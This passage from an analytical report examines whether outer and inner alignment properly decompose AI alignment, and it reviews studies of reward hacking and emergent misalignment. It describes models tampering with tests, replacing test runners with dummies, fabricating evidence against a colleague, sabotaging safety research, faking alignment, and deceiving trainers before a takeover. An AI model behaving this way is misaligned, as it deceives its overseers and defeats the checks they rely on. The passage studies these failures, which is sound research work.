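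A small average error can also become a large one when a system searches for high scores. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) discusses systems that write n answers to a question and return the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model scores the chosen answer at least as high as a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1), or about 99% for 100 answers. But the loss in true reward can grow roughly in proportion to √n, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates. Going from 1 answer to 100 could make the loss about ten times as large.

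### How wrong can the world model be?

In reply to Jenner, davidad suggested that if the world model is within 1% of reality, measured by total variation distance, its errors should add at most a 1% chance of failure. He wasn't sure this was exactly right, but thought something like it was true.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that, for a given policy, the distance between the model's distribution over whole trajectories and the real one is 1%. If the model gives the policy a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the real chance is at most 1.2%. So the remark is correct when the distance is measured over whole trajectories.

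A policy also influences which trajectories occur, so the 1% has to hold for the policy that training finds. A model could be very accurate for cautious policies but badly wrong for one that seeks out situations where the model and reality differ, which is the kind of policy Jenner was worried about.

The remark fails if the 1% refers to each step. Suppose that, at every step, the real world has a 0.0001 chance of a fatal accident that the model treats as impossible, an error a hundred times smaller than 1%. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one accident is still about 0.63, the same as for the researcher's 10,000 decisions. To keep that chance below 1%, the error per step would have to be about one in a million.

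Developers could reduce the problem by using a set of possible world models and scoring each policy by its worst result across them, as davidad also recommends. Then only one model in the set has to be close to reality. But someone still has to show that one will stay close for as long as the system runs.

### Training stories

Hubinger's other scheme, from 2021, doesn't require anyone to write down a good objective. According to a reader's *Notes on “How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning ...”*, a *training story* is an account of how training will go and what kind of model will come out of it. It has two parts, each with two components:

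- The *training goal* describes how the desired model works inside, and explains why any model of that kind would be safe and good at its task.
- The *training rationale* sets out the constraints that any trained model has to satisfy, such as fitting the training data, and explains what will nudge training towards a model that meets the goal rather than another that satisfies the same constraints.

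Outer and inner alignment are a special case in which the training goal is a model that optimises for its reward. Outer alignment makes that goal desirable, and inner alignment provides the rationale for expecting training to reach it.

The two parts entail safety only if the training goal comes with a claim about *every* model that meets it. According to the notes, this is a demanding requirement, and all three test cases fail it. "A model that searches for doors" includes the fire-service agent, which has false beliefs about what a door is. "A model that scores at least 0.90" includes the pharmacist that gives everyone the adult dose. "A model that means well and performs well" includes Kosoy's researcher. A training goal therefore has to describe what the model wants, what it believes and how it makes decisions, in enough detail to determine how it will behave in new situations.

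The rationale, in turn, has to show that the trained model *will* meet the goal, not just that the goal is compatible with the constraints. For the maze agent, the nudges have to determine whether it learns to seek doors or red things, and red may well be easier to learn. If the nudges make the right model only 95% likely, the story supports at most a 95% chance of safety.

Even then, the entailment covers only the finished model. A capable model might do harm before training ends, and some systems never stop training, so the notes add that a training story should explain why nothing bad will happen during training. If the top goal covers the training period, a refinement without that explanation is incomplete.

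Choosing "a safe model" as the training goal trivially makes any training story complete, because every model that meets that goal is safe. But the rationale then has to supply the whole argument for safety. Hubinger prevents this by requiring a description of the model's inner workings, and people who try to provide one often find that they can't. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, written in 2022 and not checked by Hubinger, applies the scheme to several published proposals. One proposal would train agents in environments that reward cooperation and inspect them with transparency tools. Nobody had described an internal algorithm that would make the cooperation reliable, so the proposal had no training goal precise enough to assess.

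Another example in the notes has a clearer goal, which is to train a model that only predicts, uses concepts that people can understand, and does no optimising of its own. Developers would study what the model has learned about the world. The hope is that training tends to produce simple models and that a pure predictor is simple. Transparency tools are meant to catch any optimiser that appears. But the world contains people who plan and pursue goals, and a model may learn to optimise by learning to predict them. If developers discard every model in which the tools detect an optimiser, they may end up with a model whose optimiser the tools can't detect.

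The scheme excludes proposals that don't depend on how the model works inside. Shah's route and davidad's are largely of this kind, since they judge a policy by its behaviour. Their parts still fit together in the same way. One claim is that every policy of a certain kind is safe, and another is that training will find such a policy.

Hubinger would also like rigorous analyses of how far training would miss its goal if the rationale were slightly wrong. e1 and e2 provide such an analysis for policies with a score. A training goal such as "searches for doors" has no obvious equivalent, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a model is from meeting it. The difference between looking for doors and looking for red things might be tiny inside the network, but it can completely change where the agent goes.

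## Are the subproblems necessary, and can they be solved together?

A refinement is complete if its parts are sufficient for the goal, even if they aren't necessary. For example, building a helicopter and learning to fly it may be sufficient for getting to work, even if there is also a bus. But the bus suggests that the helicopter is a poor choice, because building it and learning to fly it are each harder than catching the bus.

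Critics have made much the same complaint about outer and inner alignment. Some also think the two interfere with each other. That would be more serious, because a decomposition is no use if its parts can't all be solved together, even if solving them all would be sufficient.

### One plan among several

On AXRP, Christiano described the problem of intent alignment as an "or of ands". There are several approaches, any one of which might succeed, and each has its own list of things that have to go right. He talks about outer and inner alignment mostly for one kind of approach, a "two step plan":

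1. Develop an objective that captures what people want well enough.
2. Build a system that has internalised that objective, or at least does no optimising beyond pursuing it.

Other approaches often don't divide like this. Even where the division makes sense, Christiano suspects that the techniques that eventually work won't separate into one set for each step. He uses the division mainly to pick an easier problem to start with.

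The easier problem assumes low stakes, meaning that no single bad decision does much damage. A good reward function is then enough, because developers can keep retraining the system on its mistakes, and it doesn't matter much whether the system has internalised its training objective. The assumption excludes many cases, such as a system that behaves well except that it starts killing people once in a quadrillion decisions. But Christiano likes it because it is about the environment rather than the algorithm. Researchers who instead assume that an agent will internalise its training objective are relying on a "magical ingredient", and may be moving most of the difficulty into that assumption.

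davidad gives a counterexample to the claim that inner alignment is necessary. Imagine that training somehow produced an exact digital copy of a human mind. People pursue all sorts of things, such as food and friendship, so the copy would do plenty of optimising that has nothing to do with the base objective. It would therefore fail Christiano's second step. Yet at least a few people are probably ethical enough that a copy of them would not cause a catastrophe.

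The example shows that such a system is possible, but nobody knows how to make one. The example also depends on the two-step plan's strict definition of inner alignment. Hubinger's 2020 definition requires only that the optimal policy for the mesa-objective be acceptable according to the base objective. An ethical person might count as inner aligned under that definition, if a person has a single mesa-objective at all.

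### Turner's case against the two-step plan

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the plan is a poor choice. He criticises an ambitious version, in which developers capture what they want very closely in an objective, train an AI on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Hubinger partly agrees. In a remark Turner quotes, he says the "biggest mistake" in the original terminology was the assumption that developers should first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimises it.

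Turner thinks that an objective that is safe for a very capable agent to optimise may be harder to find than an aligned agent. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. An AI that learns to care about the grader's estimates doesn't care about diamonds, and will make them only if it can't think of another plan with a higher estimate. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will give some plans high scores for reasons unrelated to its purpose, because there are exponentially many possible plans and a superintelligent AI would be searching for the ones with these undeserved scores.

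As evidence, Turner points out that nobody has found a safe objective even for tasks that sound much simpler than serving human values, such as making diamonds, or duplicating a strawberry and then doing nothing else. He infers that the difficulty comes from grading itself, not from the complexity of the goal. This is a reasonable inference about grading, but his claim compares grading with other approaches, and nobody has demonstrated another way to make a superintelligent AI care about diamonds either.

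The two-step plan also assumes that the loss function, the score that training minimises, should express the developers' goal. Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. The loss function only supplies a series of adjustments to the network. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but the treats help teach the dog to stand.

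On this view, the loss function's output late in training may not matter, because a superintelligent AI that didn't want to change could secretly set its learning rate to zero. Turner would therefore focus on the earlier stages, when the AI's values are still forming.

The chisel metaphor describes training well, and it fits Demski's observation that a base objective's values outside the training data can't influence the result. But developers can't use it to work out which adjustments will produce an AI that cares about people. One reviewer of Turner's essay accepted the metaphor but drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment is harder than it seemed because developers have even less control over what they get.

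Turner's other main argument starts from the fact that people have brain circuitry that generates rewards, but don't grow up caring only about rewards or whatever triggers them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect his friends is not maximising his reward. Turner concludes that human values are inner alignment *failures* with respect to this circuitry, and that insisting on inner alignment rules out "the only empirically known way to form human-compatible values". He also cites a woman whose behaviour shows roughly what optimising this circuitry looks like. She discovered that her brain implant for chronic pain could produce erotic sensations, and spent whole days stimulating herself, neglecting her family and her hygiene.

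Turner guesses that this argument is worth "around a bit or so" of evidence against the two-step approach, which would halve the odds in its favor. Someone who gave even odds to inner alignment successes and failures being the right way to give an AI human-compatible values would now put about 33% on successes, a modest shift. People are also an imperfect model for a safe superintelligence, since no individual person has ever had that much power.

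### Can the grader and the agent both succeed?

Even if Turner is right on all these points, outer and inner alignment might still be sufficient. But he also objects that the approach sets its parts against each other. The agent works to find plans with high scores, while the grader has to work to avoid being fooled by them. He quotes a comparison with a toaster that has one element to heat the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it.

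Requirements engineers can check whether a tension like this is a real conflict by seeing whether the goals diverge, as the ambulance service's did when a second incident was reported. They call the circumstance that makes the goals incompatible a *boundary condition*. In *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) consider it necessary to resolve inconsistencies between goals sooner or later for the software to succeed.

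*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example of a controller for a mine pump with two goals. The pump should be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. The controller can meet both goals for years, as long as high water and methane don't occur together. When they do, it has to violate one of them.

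Formally, BC is a boundary condition for the goals G1 to Gn if it meets three requirements:

- {BC, G1, ..., Gn, Dom} ⊨ false. The goals can't all hold if BC occurs.
- {BC, ∧j≠i Gj, Dom} ⊭ false for each i from 1 to n. Dropping any one goal removes the contradiction.
- BC is not simply ¬(G1 ∧ ... ∧ Gn). Otherwise almost any two goals would diverge, since they can't both hold when one of them fails.

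Turner doesn't use this vocabulary, so the following check is original. The plan's two goals, in a simple form, are:

- Of all the plans it can find, the agent carries out the one with the highest score.
- The agent never carries out a plan that the grader overrates.

Suppose there are three ways to get a good score from the diamond grader:

| Plan | Diamonds produced | Grader's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
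| Dig up diamonds | 100 | 100 |
| Fill a vault with cut glass | 0 | 60 |
| Show the grader a fake video of an enormous vault | 0 | 1,000 |

The grader overrates the glass, but this does no harm because digging still scores higher. An agent that can think of only the first two plans will dig. An agent clever enough to think of the video will choose it. So an overrated plan causes a conflict only if it has the highest score of any plan the agent can find.

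It meets all three requirements. If the grader overrates the best-scoring plan, the agent can't meet both goals. The agent could dig if it didn't have to choose the best-scoring plan, and it could show the video if it were allowed to fool the grader. It can also fail to meet the goals in other ways, for instance by picking the glass by mistake.

A more capable agent can find more plans, so developers can bring about the boundary condition by improving the agent, even if they leave the grader unchanged.

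Turner describes a case that is especially hard to avoid. Any real grader produces its score on a physical device, and an agent that can affect the world may be able to tamper with that device. A penalty may not deter it. Suppose honest work earns 1 point an hour and tampering loses 1,000 points an hour, but after ten hours of tampering the agent controls the device and can award itself 1,000 points an hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, honest work earns 8,760 points, while tampering earns 8,750 × 1,000 − 10,000 = 8,740,000.

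None of this makes outer and inner alignment inconsistent as Hubinger and davidad define them. Hubinger's outer alignment and davidad's reward specification both require every optimal policy to be good. If that requirement is met, a bad policy can't score best, so the boundary condition can't occur. A commenter told davidad that some policies would probably do harm while fooling J, his function for scoring whole policies. He agreed that this was true for most choices of J, but replied that it would then be a problem with outer alignment. Tampering with a device also doesn't change the value of J, because J is a mathematical function.

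When the grader's goal is this strong, a bad policy with the top score violates it whatever the agent does. Such a policy is then an obstacle to a single goal, which van Lamsweerde and Letier treat as the simplest case of a conflict. The two steps are consistent in theory, but only because the first now includes making the grader safe against the agent's strongest possible search. If developers test the grader only on plans that present agents produce, they have met a weaker goal, which does diverge from the agent's.

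### Ways to avoid the conflict

In the mine, engineers could resolve the conflict by weakening one goal, so that the pump runs when the water is high unless there is methane. For an AI, designers could weaken either the demand on the grader or the demand on the agent.

Christiano's version requires less of the grader. After reading a draft of Turner's essay, he clarified that the reward only has to track how good an action is, in the states the AI can reach, closely enough that the AI can't predict where the two differ. An AI that can't tell which plans the grader overrates can't deliberately seek them out. This requirement becomes harder to meet as the AI gets better at predicting.

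Turner wants to change the demand on the agent, and he accepts at least one version of outer and inner alignment that does so. In this version, which Hubinger gave him privately, developers aim for a model with the goal that the reward function *describes*. Turner illustrates it with someone who watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The AI could fool this person by replacing the window with a convincing display. But if the AI has come to care about gold coins, it has no reason to fool them, so the weakness in the grading does no harm.

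To check this account with Hubinger, Turner wrote an imaginary dialogue between them, which Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his views. Hubinger's character cautions that, in practice, developers would probably need more reward data to make sure the AI hadn't also learned to pursue silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception during training. The grader and agent are no longer in conflict, but the developers still have to get the right goal into the AI.

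Another researcher, Daniel Ziegler, asks for two guarantees. Developers should be able to grade every training situation that the AI can understand, and the AI should avoid catastrophic decisions in every situation it could meet in use. Turner thinks that this is still more than anyone needs, and that trying to achieve it could backfire. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and its developers want to make sure that it never leaves the lab without permission. They test it with a boundary condition, an emergency in which asking permission conflicts with saving a life. The AI believes that someone outside will die if it stops to ask, so it leaves to help. The developers penalise it, and it becomes less inclined to help people.

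davidad agrees with Turner that inner alignment, in the sense of Christiano's second step, is neither necessary nor sufficient. But he thinks that his own two steps, reward specification and adequate policy learning, are sufficient and helpful, and may be relatively tractable. He readily calls them unnecessary, as just one possible way to divide the problem. So he and Turner disagree mainly about which route is easier, and a completeness check can't settle that.

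### Has Turner changed his mind?

Part of Turner's case rests on his earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward to completing its task when it can't have both. Turner argued that reinforcement learning would probably not produce such agents. In September 2023 he added a note saying that the essay was about one family of methods, model-free policy gradients, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns.

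By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the answers the tests expected instead of solving the problem. Many people call this "reward hacking", and some asked Turner whether it proved him wrong. In *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he argues that these models find unintended solutions but aren't seeking the reward itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

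Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously. He used to argue that an AI would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it knew what reward was. People, similarly, value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen an existing tendency to seek it. This also weakens the argument from human values, because children don't start out with that knowledge. Turner still maintains that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings.

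Some commenters on the update were not convinced by his distinction. One argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", but that their idea of solving it can include tampering with the tests, so it is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. The same commenter thought the evidence was against *pure* reward optimisers. Another commenter mentioned an AI that had to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. It isn't clear whether the timer was part of the reward or only an input to it, like a camera.

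Whether an AI seeks reward makes little difference to the conflict between grader and agent. An AI that looks for whatever passes the tests can settle on a solution that scores higher than it should, even if it doesn't seek the reward itself. Training still needs accurate grading even if reward is thought of as a chisel that shapes the model, because rewarding a model for copying in the expected answers will strengthen whatever led it to do so.

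## Can every alignment failure be assigned to one subproblem?

Researchers use the distinction between outer and inner alignment to classify failures as well as to plan work. When an AI system misbehaves, they ask whether its reward was wrong (outer misalignment) or whether the system learned the wrong thing from a good reward (inner misalignment).

In obstacle analysis, this amounts to splitting one large obstacle, "the system behaves badly", into alternatives. Alrajeh and colleagues call such a split an OR-refinement, in which each alternative is enough to bring about the larger obstacle. Let O be the larger obstacle and O1 to On the alternatives. Two separate tests apply:

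- Exhaustiveness: {¬O1, ..., ¬On, Dom} ⊨ ¬O. As with a domain-complete set of obstacles, O can't occur if none of the alternatives does.
- Disjointness: {Oi, Oj, Dom} ⊨ false whenever i and j differ. No two alternatives can occur together.

Suppose we list three reasons an ambulance can be late: the crew is lost, the ambulance is stuck in traffic, or it has broken down. These categories overlap, because a crew can take a wrong turn into a traffic jam and be both lost and stuck. The list is also incomplete, because the crew might have left late when nobody could find the keys.

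### A quiz about pull requests

In 2023 Rohin Shah published a quiz that he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The quiz describes an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Programmers describe what they want and check the result. If the result is useful, they merge it and the AI gets a reward.

In the short version of the story, the programmers judge every request correctly during training. After release, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements.

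The long version adds that the AI had noticed it was in training. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms, and it wrote useful requests only to trick the programmers into trusting it.

Most of the researchers called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all called the long version inner misalignment. These answers can't both be right, because the long version only adds information to the short one. If the long version is clearly inner misalignment, the short version must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

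One possible defense of the researchers is that they were guessing the most likely explanation. If AIs that build such farms had rarely been deceiving their trainers, "outer" could be a good guess for the short version, and the extra information would then change the answer. One commenter had reasoned roughly this way. Shah doubts that many of the others did, since most researchers would probably consider the long version a fairly likely explanation of the short one. He suspects that people say "outer" for descriptions of the training process and "inner" for descriptions of the AI's thinking, although most failures involve both. The researchers quickly changed their minds once they discussed the scenarios.

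Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tell a similar story in *Goal Misgeneralization* about an AI that steals billions and bribes people to click "merge". They present this as the result of learning a wrong goal from correct feedback, which would make it inner misalignment.

### Which objective did the developers use?

One way to classify failures is to compare the *ideal* objective (what the designers wish for), the *design* objective (the system's base objective) and the *revealed* objective (roughly its behavioural objective). A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment.

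To classify the farms, we have to know the design objective. If it is how useful a programmer judges a request to be, forced merges of useless code score badly and the failure is inner. If it is whether a programmer clicks "merge", they score very well and the failure is outer. The two objectives agree on every request in training, so choosing between them means deciding what the reward would have been in a situation that never came up. The long version of the story doesn't help us decide.

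A commenter on the quiz applied davidad's split into reward specification and adequate policy learning, and thought both versions were mainly failures of reward specification because nobody had properly defined the function meant to score the AI. Another commenter pointed out that developers can often find out what reward they would have given, for instance by asking the programmers. But that hypothetical reward had no influence on the AI, so it is an odd basis for classifying what the AI did.

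The same question arises in a simpler form in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. When the red line wasn't in the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training reward is compatible with both.

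Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts from a similar classification. Ngo considers a policy that competently does something undesirable in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give this behavior a high score, and inner if it would give it a low score. Ngo notes that this classification works best when the new environment resembles the old one, because there are many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to a very different environment.

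Ngo treats reward tampering as a separate category, because the agent gets a high score for behaviour that the intact reward function might have scored very low. Outer and inner misalignment therefore don't cover every failure in Ngo's scheme. Forcing people to click "merge" looks a lot like tampering.

Even a fully specified reward function doesn't always settle which subproblem a failure belongs to. John Wentworth argued in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) that with perfect optimisation, deception is always an outer alignment failure. He reasoned that an AI that pretends to be aligned during training either gets the best possible training score or doesn't. If it does, the training objective gives the highest score to a malicious policy, so outer alignment has failed. If it doesn't, training has failed to find the best policy, which perfect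 optimisation rules out.

Hubinger replied that he always classifies deception as an *inner* failure. Under his definition, outer alignment depends on how a policy would score on all possible data, including situations in which the AI stops pretending. Another critic objected that training never matches the real world exactly, so Wentworth's usage would make practically every failure after release an outer one. Wentworth then acknowledged that the others were using the terms differently and restated the argument as the claim that outer alignment, the absence of generalisation errors, and full optimisation together give alignment.

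### What counts as good feedback?

Shah's next classification is based on the feedback the system received rather than on hypothetical rewards. A failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalised badly. This helps developers choose a remedy, since they can respond to an outer failure by improving the feedback and to an inner one by training on more varied situations.

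But the classification depends on what "good" feedback means. If good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones, both versions of the quiz are inner failures, because the programmers merged only useful requests. If it must also reward outputs only when the AI chose them for the right reasons, the long version becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded requests that the AI wrote to trick them. The short version is then ambiguous, because it doesn't give the AI's reasons.

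Shah and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a real system. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a language model, on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have had little training on harmful questions and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be an inner failure. But OpenAI had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, which would be an outer failure. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the classification was still unclear. As Shah says of his own scheme, nobody has specified how much bad feedback makes a failure outer.

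A commenter raised a different objection, that the two classes don't cover every failure. Suppose developers train a superintelligent AI with good feedback and no distribution shift, and it causes a catastrophe during training. This failure involves neither bad feedback nor bad generalisation to a new kind of situation.

Shah replied that one can pick a moment and treat everything the AI learned from before then as training data, and everything afterwards as a test. For a catastrophe, the natural moment is when the AI starts to carry out its plan.

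Shah and colleagues had already used this device for an agent that earns reward by chopping trees and never stops learning. Trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent is so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increases its reward, so it doesn't need to learn restraint. Once it is competent, it usually cuts down every tree and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop sustainably. In other runs, trees cannot grow back once they are all gone, and the agent drives them extinct. The agent causes the distribution shift itself by becoming more skilful.

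The commenter still objected that every situation after the chosen moment might be identical to an earlier one, with good feedback throughout. Shah answered that his scheme would still classify such a failure, though "generalisation" would be a misleading name for it, and that he didn't expect this to happen. Wentworth's three conditions describe such a case better. If an AI has had good feedback on exactly that situation and still acts badly, training has not fully optimised it.

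### Which cause was the main one?

Many failures involve both a slightly wrong reward and some bad generalisation. Ngo refines the distinction between outer and inner failures by calling a failure outer if it is due mainly to incorrect rewards and inner if it is due mainly to inductive biases. Both factors contribute to everything a trained policy does, so Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and inner if even large changes would have made little difference.

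Shah didn't classify the quiz's two versions on this basis, so the verdicts here are this report's own. Both versions first appear to be inner failures, since none of the rewards was incorrect. But the commenter who thought the short version was probably an outer failure was using "outer" in this causal sense. Shah took the commenter to be counting both the rewards and the choice of training situations as part of outer alignment. On that view, developers who never trained the AI on situations where it could coerce a programmer made an outer mistake.

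In the long version, the AI behaved perfectly throughout training, so rewards based only on behaviour had nothing to penalise. If developers could also base rewards on what happens inside the network, a few penalties for deceptive planning might have been enough, and the same failure would then count as outer. Ngo accepts that the boundary moves as techniques improve, and thinks turning inner failures into more visible outer ones is a useful step towards fixing them.

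Ngo's preferred framing of alignment defines misalignment by a policy's internal goals rather than its behaviour. Under this definition, a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, so any harm it does falls outside both classes.

| Basis of the classification | Choice that someone has to make | Short version | Long version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | The design objective is usefulness, as a programmer judges it | Inner | Inner |
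| Objectives | The design objective is getting a programmer to click "merge" | Outer | Outer |
| Feedback | Good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| Feedback | Good feedback rewards good outputs chosen for good reasons | Ambiguous | Outer |
| Main cause | Only the rewards count as outer, and they depend only on behaviour | Probably inner | Inner |
| Main cause | Training situations and penalties for internal planning also count as outer | Possibly outer | Possibly outer |

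None of the rows gives the combination that most of the researchers chose, outer for the short version and inner for the long one.

### Two cleaner cases

Some failures are much easier to place. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. The reward was wrong in the game the agent trained on, so this is an outer failure under all three classifications.

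CoinRun is the usual example of an inner failure. An agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. A program awards the points, so we know what the reward would have been in the new levels.

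An agent like this can still look fairly successful. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends may explain all of this small difference.

CoinRun can also count as an outer alignment failure under some definitions. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, so anyone who counts the choice of training levels as part of outer alignment can call this an outer failure. Wentworth's original usage also allows that label, because moving right was an excellent policy in training.

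### Good answers with bad reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment in which a model's behaviour got worse although every answer in its training data was honest. The experimenters used coding problems that came with several tests, one of them incorrect. A model could pass the incorrect test only by cheating, which meant writing a special case for it. When they told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, it cheated 28% of the time. They then removed that instruction and trained the model on only the honest solutions, together with its written reasoning.

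The model then cheated more often on new problems of exactly the same kind. It cheated less when the experimenters left the instruction in during training. They think the model's reasoning explains the difference. About half of the honest solutions came with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, so training on honest solutions also reinforced reasoning about tests.

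This is close to the case that Shah's commenter worried about, with good answers and no distribution shift in the problems. If good feedback is only about outputs, the failure is inner, even though the model faced no new kind of problem. The failure is outer if good feedback is also about reasons. The experimenters didn't train a model on the answers alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible. The effect also varied between models. GPT-4o cheated more after training on this data. GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, cheated less, but still more than it did after ordinary training on honest answers.

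### When a flawed reward affects more than the task

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a flawed reward for coding could change how a model behaved elsewhere. They gave models information about ways to cheat, either in their instructions or through synthetic documents (artificial articles and papers) added to the training text. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit and report success before any test could run.

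The models learned to reward hack. They also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as cooperating with malicious people, sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow flaw to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Models trained this way still hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappears.

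In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI repeated the study with openly available models. They found that reward hacking was consistent but wider misalignment was not. Among the models that had learned about the cheats from documents and then used them, the misalignment score, an average of six tests, ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%.

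In the run that scored 12.8%, most of the score came from one test. In that test, the model works for a trading firm and learns that it will get a larger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. It fabricated evidence against a colleague in 65% of trials, but scored no more than 5.5% on any other test. A comparison model trained without the opportunity to hack also became more misaligned, so it is less clear how much of this was due to hacking.

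Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misalignment beyond the reward hacking itself. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But the training caused essentially no change on the misalignment tests from Anthropic's study. Even telling the models never to reward hack, while still rewarding them for it, didn't make them more broadly misaligned.

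Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that synthetic documents may teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait and associate it with a malicious character. They also can't rule out that their training was too short or too narrow. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour.

The clearest comparison is in Jose and Stastny (2026), *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and measured misalignment with a combined score from 0 to 1. They ran each training method for the original model five times, and each method for a version first trained on synthetic documents four times.

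| What the model learned about reward hacking | Wider misalignment after it learned to hack |
| --- | --- |
| How to do it, with no excuse for doing it | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| How to do it, with instructions saying that it was acceptable during training | About the same as models that never learned to hack |
| From 56,000 earlier documents, that it helps developers find weaknesses | 0.37 to 0.55 |

Hacking models in all these groups were trained with the same flawed reward. The models with no excuse and those with the documents both ended up hacking almost 100% of the time. The documents seemed to have worked, because the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates, but they made the wider misalignment worse. The documents had already caused some misalignment before reinforcement learning, mostly on one test, but the difference between the two groups remained when Jose and Stastny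 left that test out.

They think the documents failed because pretraining had already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour. When they used other documents to create a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack started reasoning that way about ethical questions. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, so they don't show how common such effects are.

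### Are outer and inner alignment independent?

Outer and inner alignment are independent as definitions, because a system can have a good reward and a bad mesa-objective, or the reverse. Treating them as independent jobs also assumes that a mistake in the reward won't affect how the system generalises. That assumption was wrong in the cases where wider misalignment appeared. For example, a reward that only checked computer programs influenced whether a model would frame a colleague.

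The assumption can also fail in the other direction. The documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment were meant to improve how the model generalised, and they would have looked successful to anyone who only asked the model what it thought of reward hacking. The harm became clear after training with a flawed reward. A method for improving generalisation therefore needs testing with reward errors that developers are likely to make, as well as with a reward that has no loopholes.

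It is also hard to say which subproblem the case of the framed colleague belongs to. The feedback in training was bad, which suggests an outer failure. But the reward came only from running tests on code, so it had no score for framing people, and someone would have to invent one to compare objectives. Looking for the main cause doesn't help much either, because Jose and Stastny could prevent most of the wider misalignment either by closing the loopholes in the tests or by leaving them open and changing the instructions.

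Overlap between subproblems doesn't make a decomposition incomplete, but it makes the work harder to divide. Each team may leave the case of the framed colleague to the other. One team's solution can also make the other's job harder. For example, inoculation prompts can speed up the reward hacking that the reward team is trying to stop.

Shah recommends using outer and inner alignment to structure a plan rather than to classify failures. In his example, developers first decide what good feedback is, then build a process that provides it, and then look for new situations where the AI would act badly. If they decide that good feedback rewards actions only when they are taken for good reasons, whoever builds the feedback process must also find out whether the pull-request writer is deceiving them, even though most researchers would call that an inner alignment problem.

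## What can still go wrong when each AI system is aligned with its user's intent?

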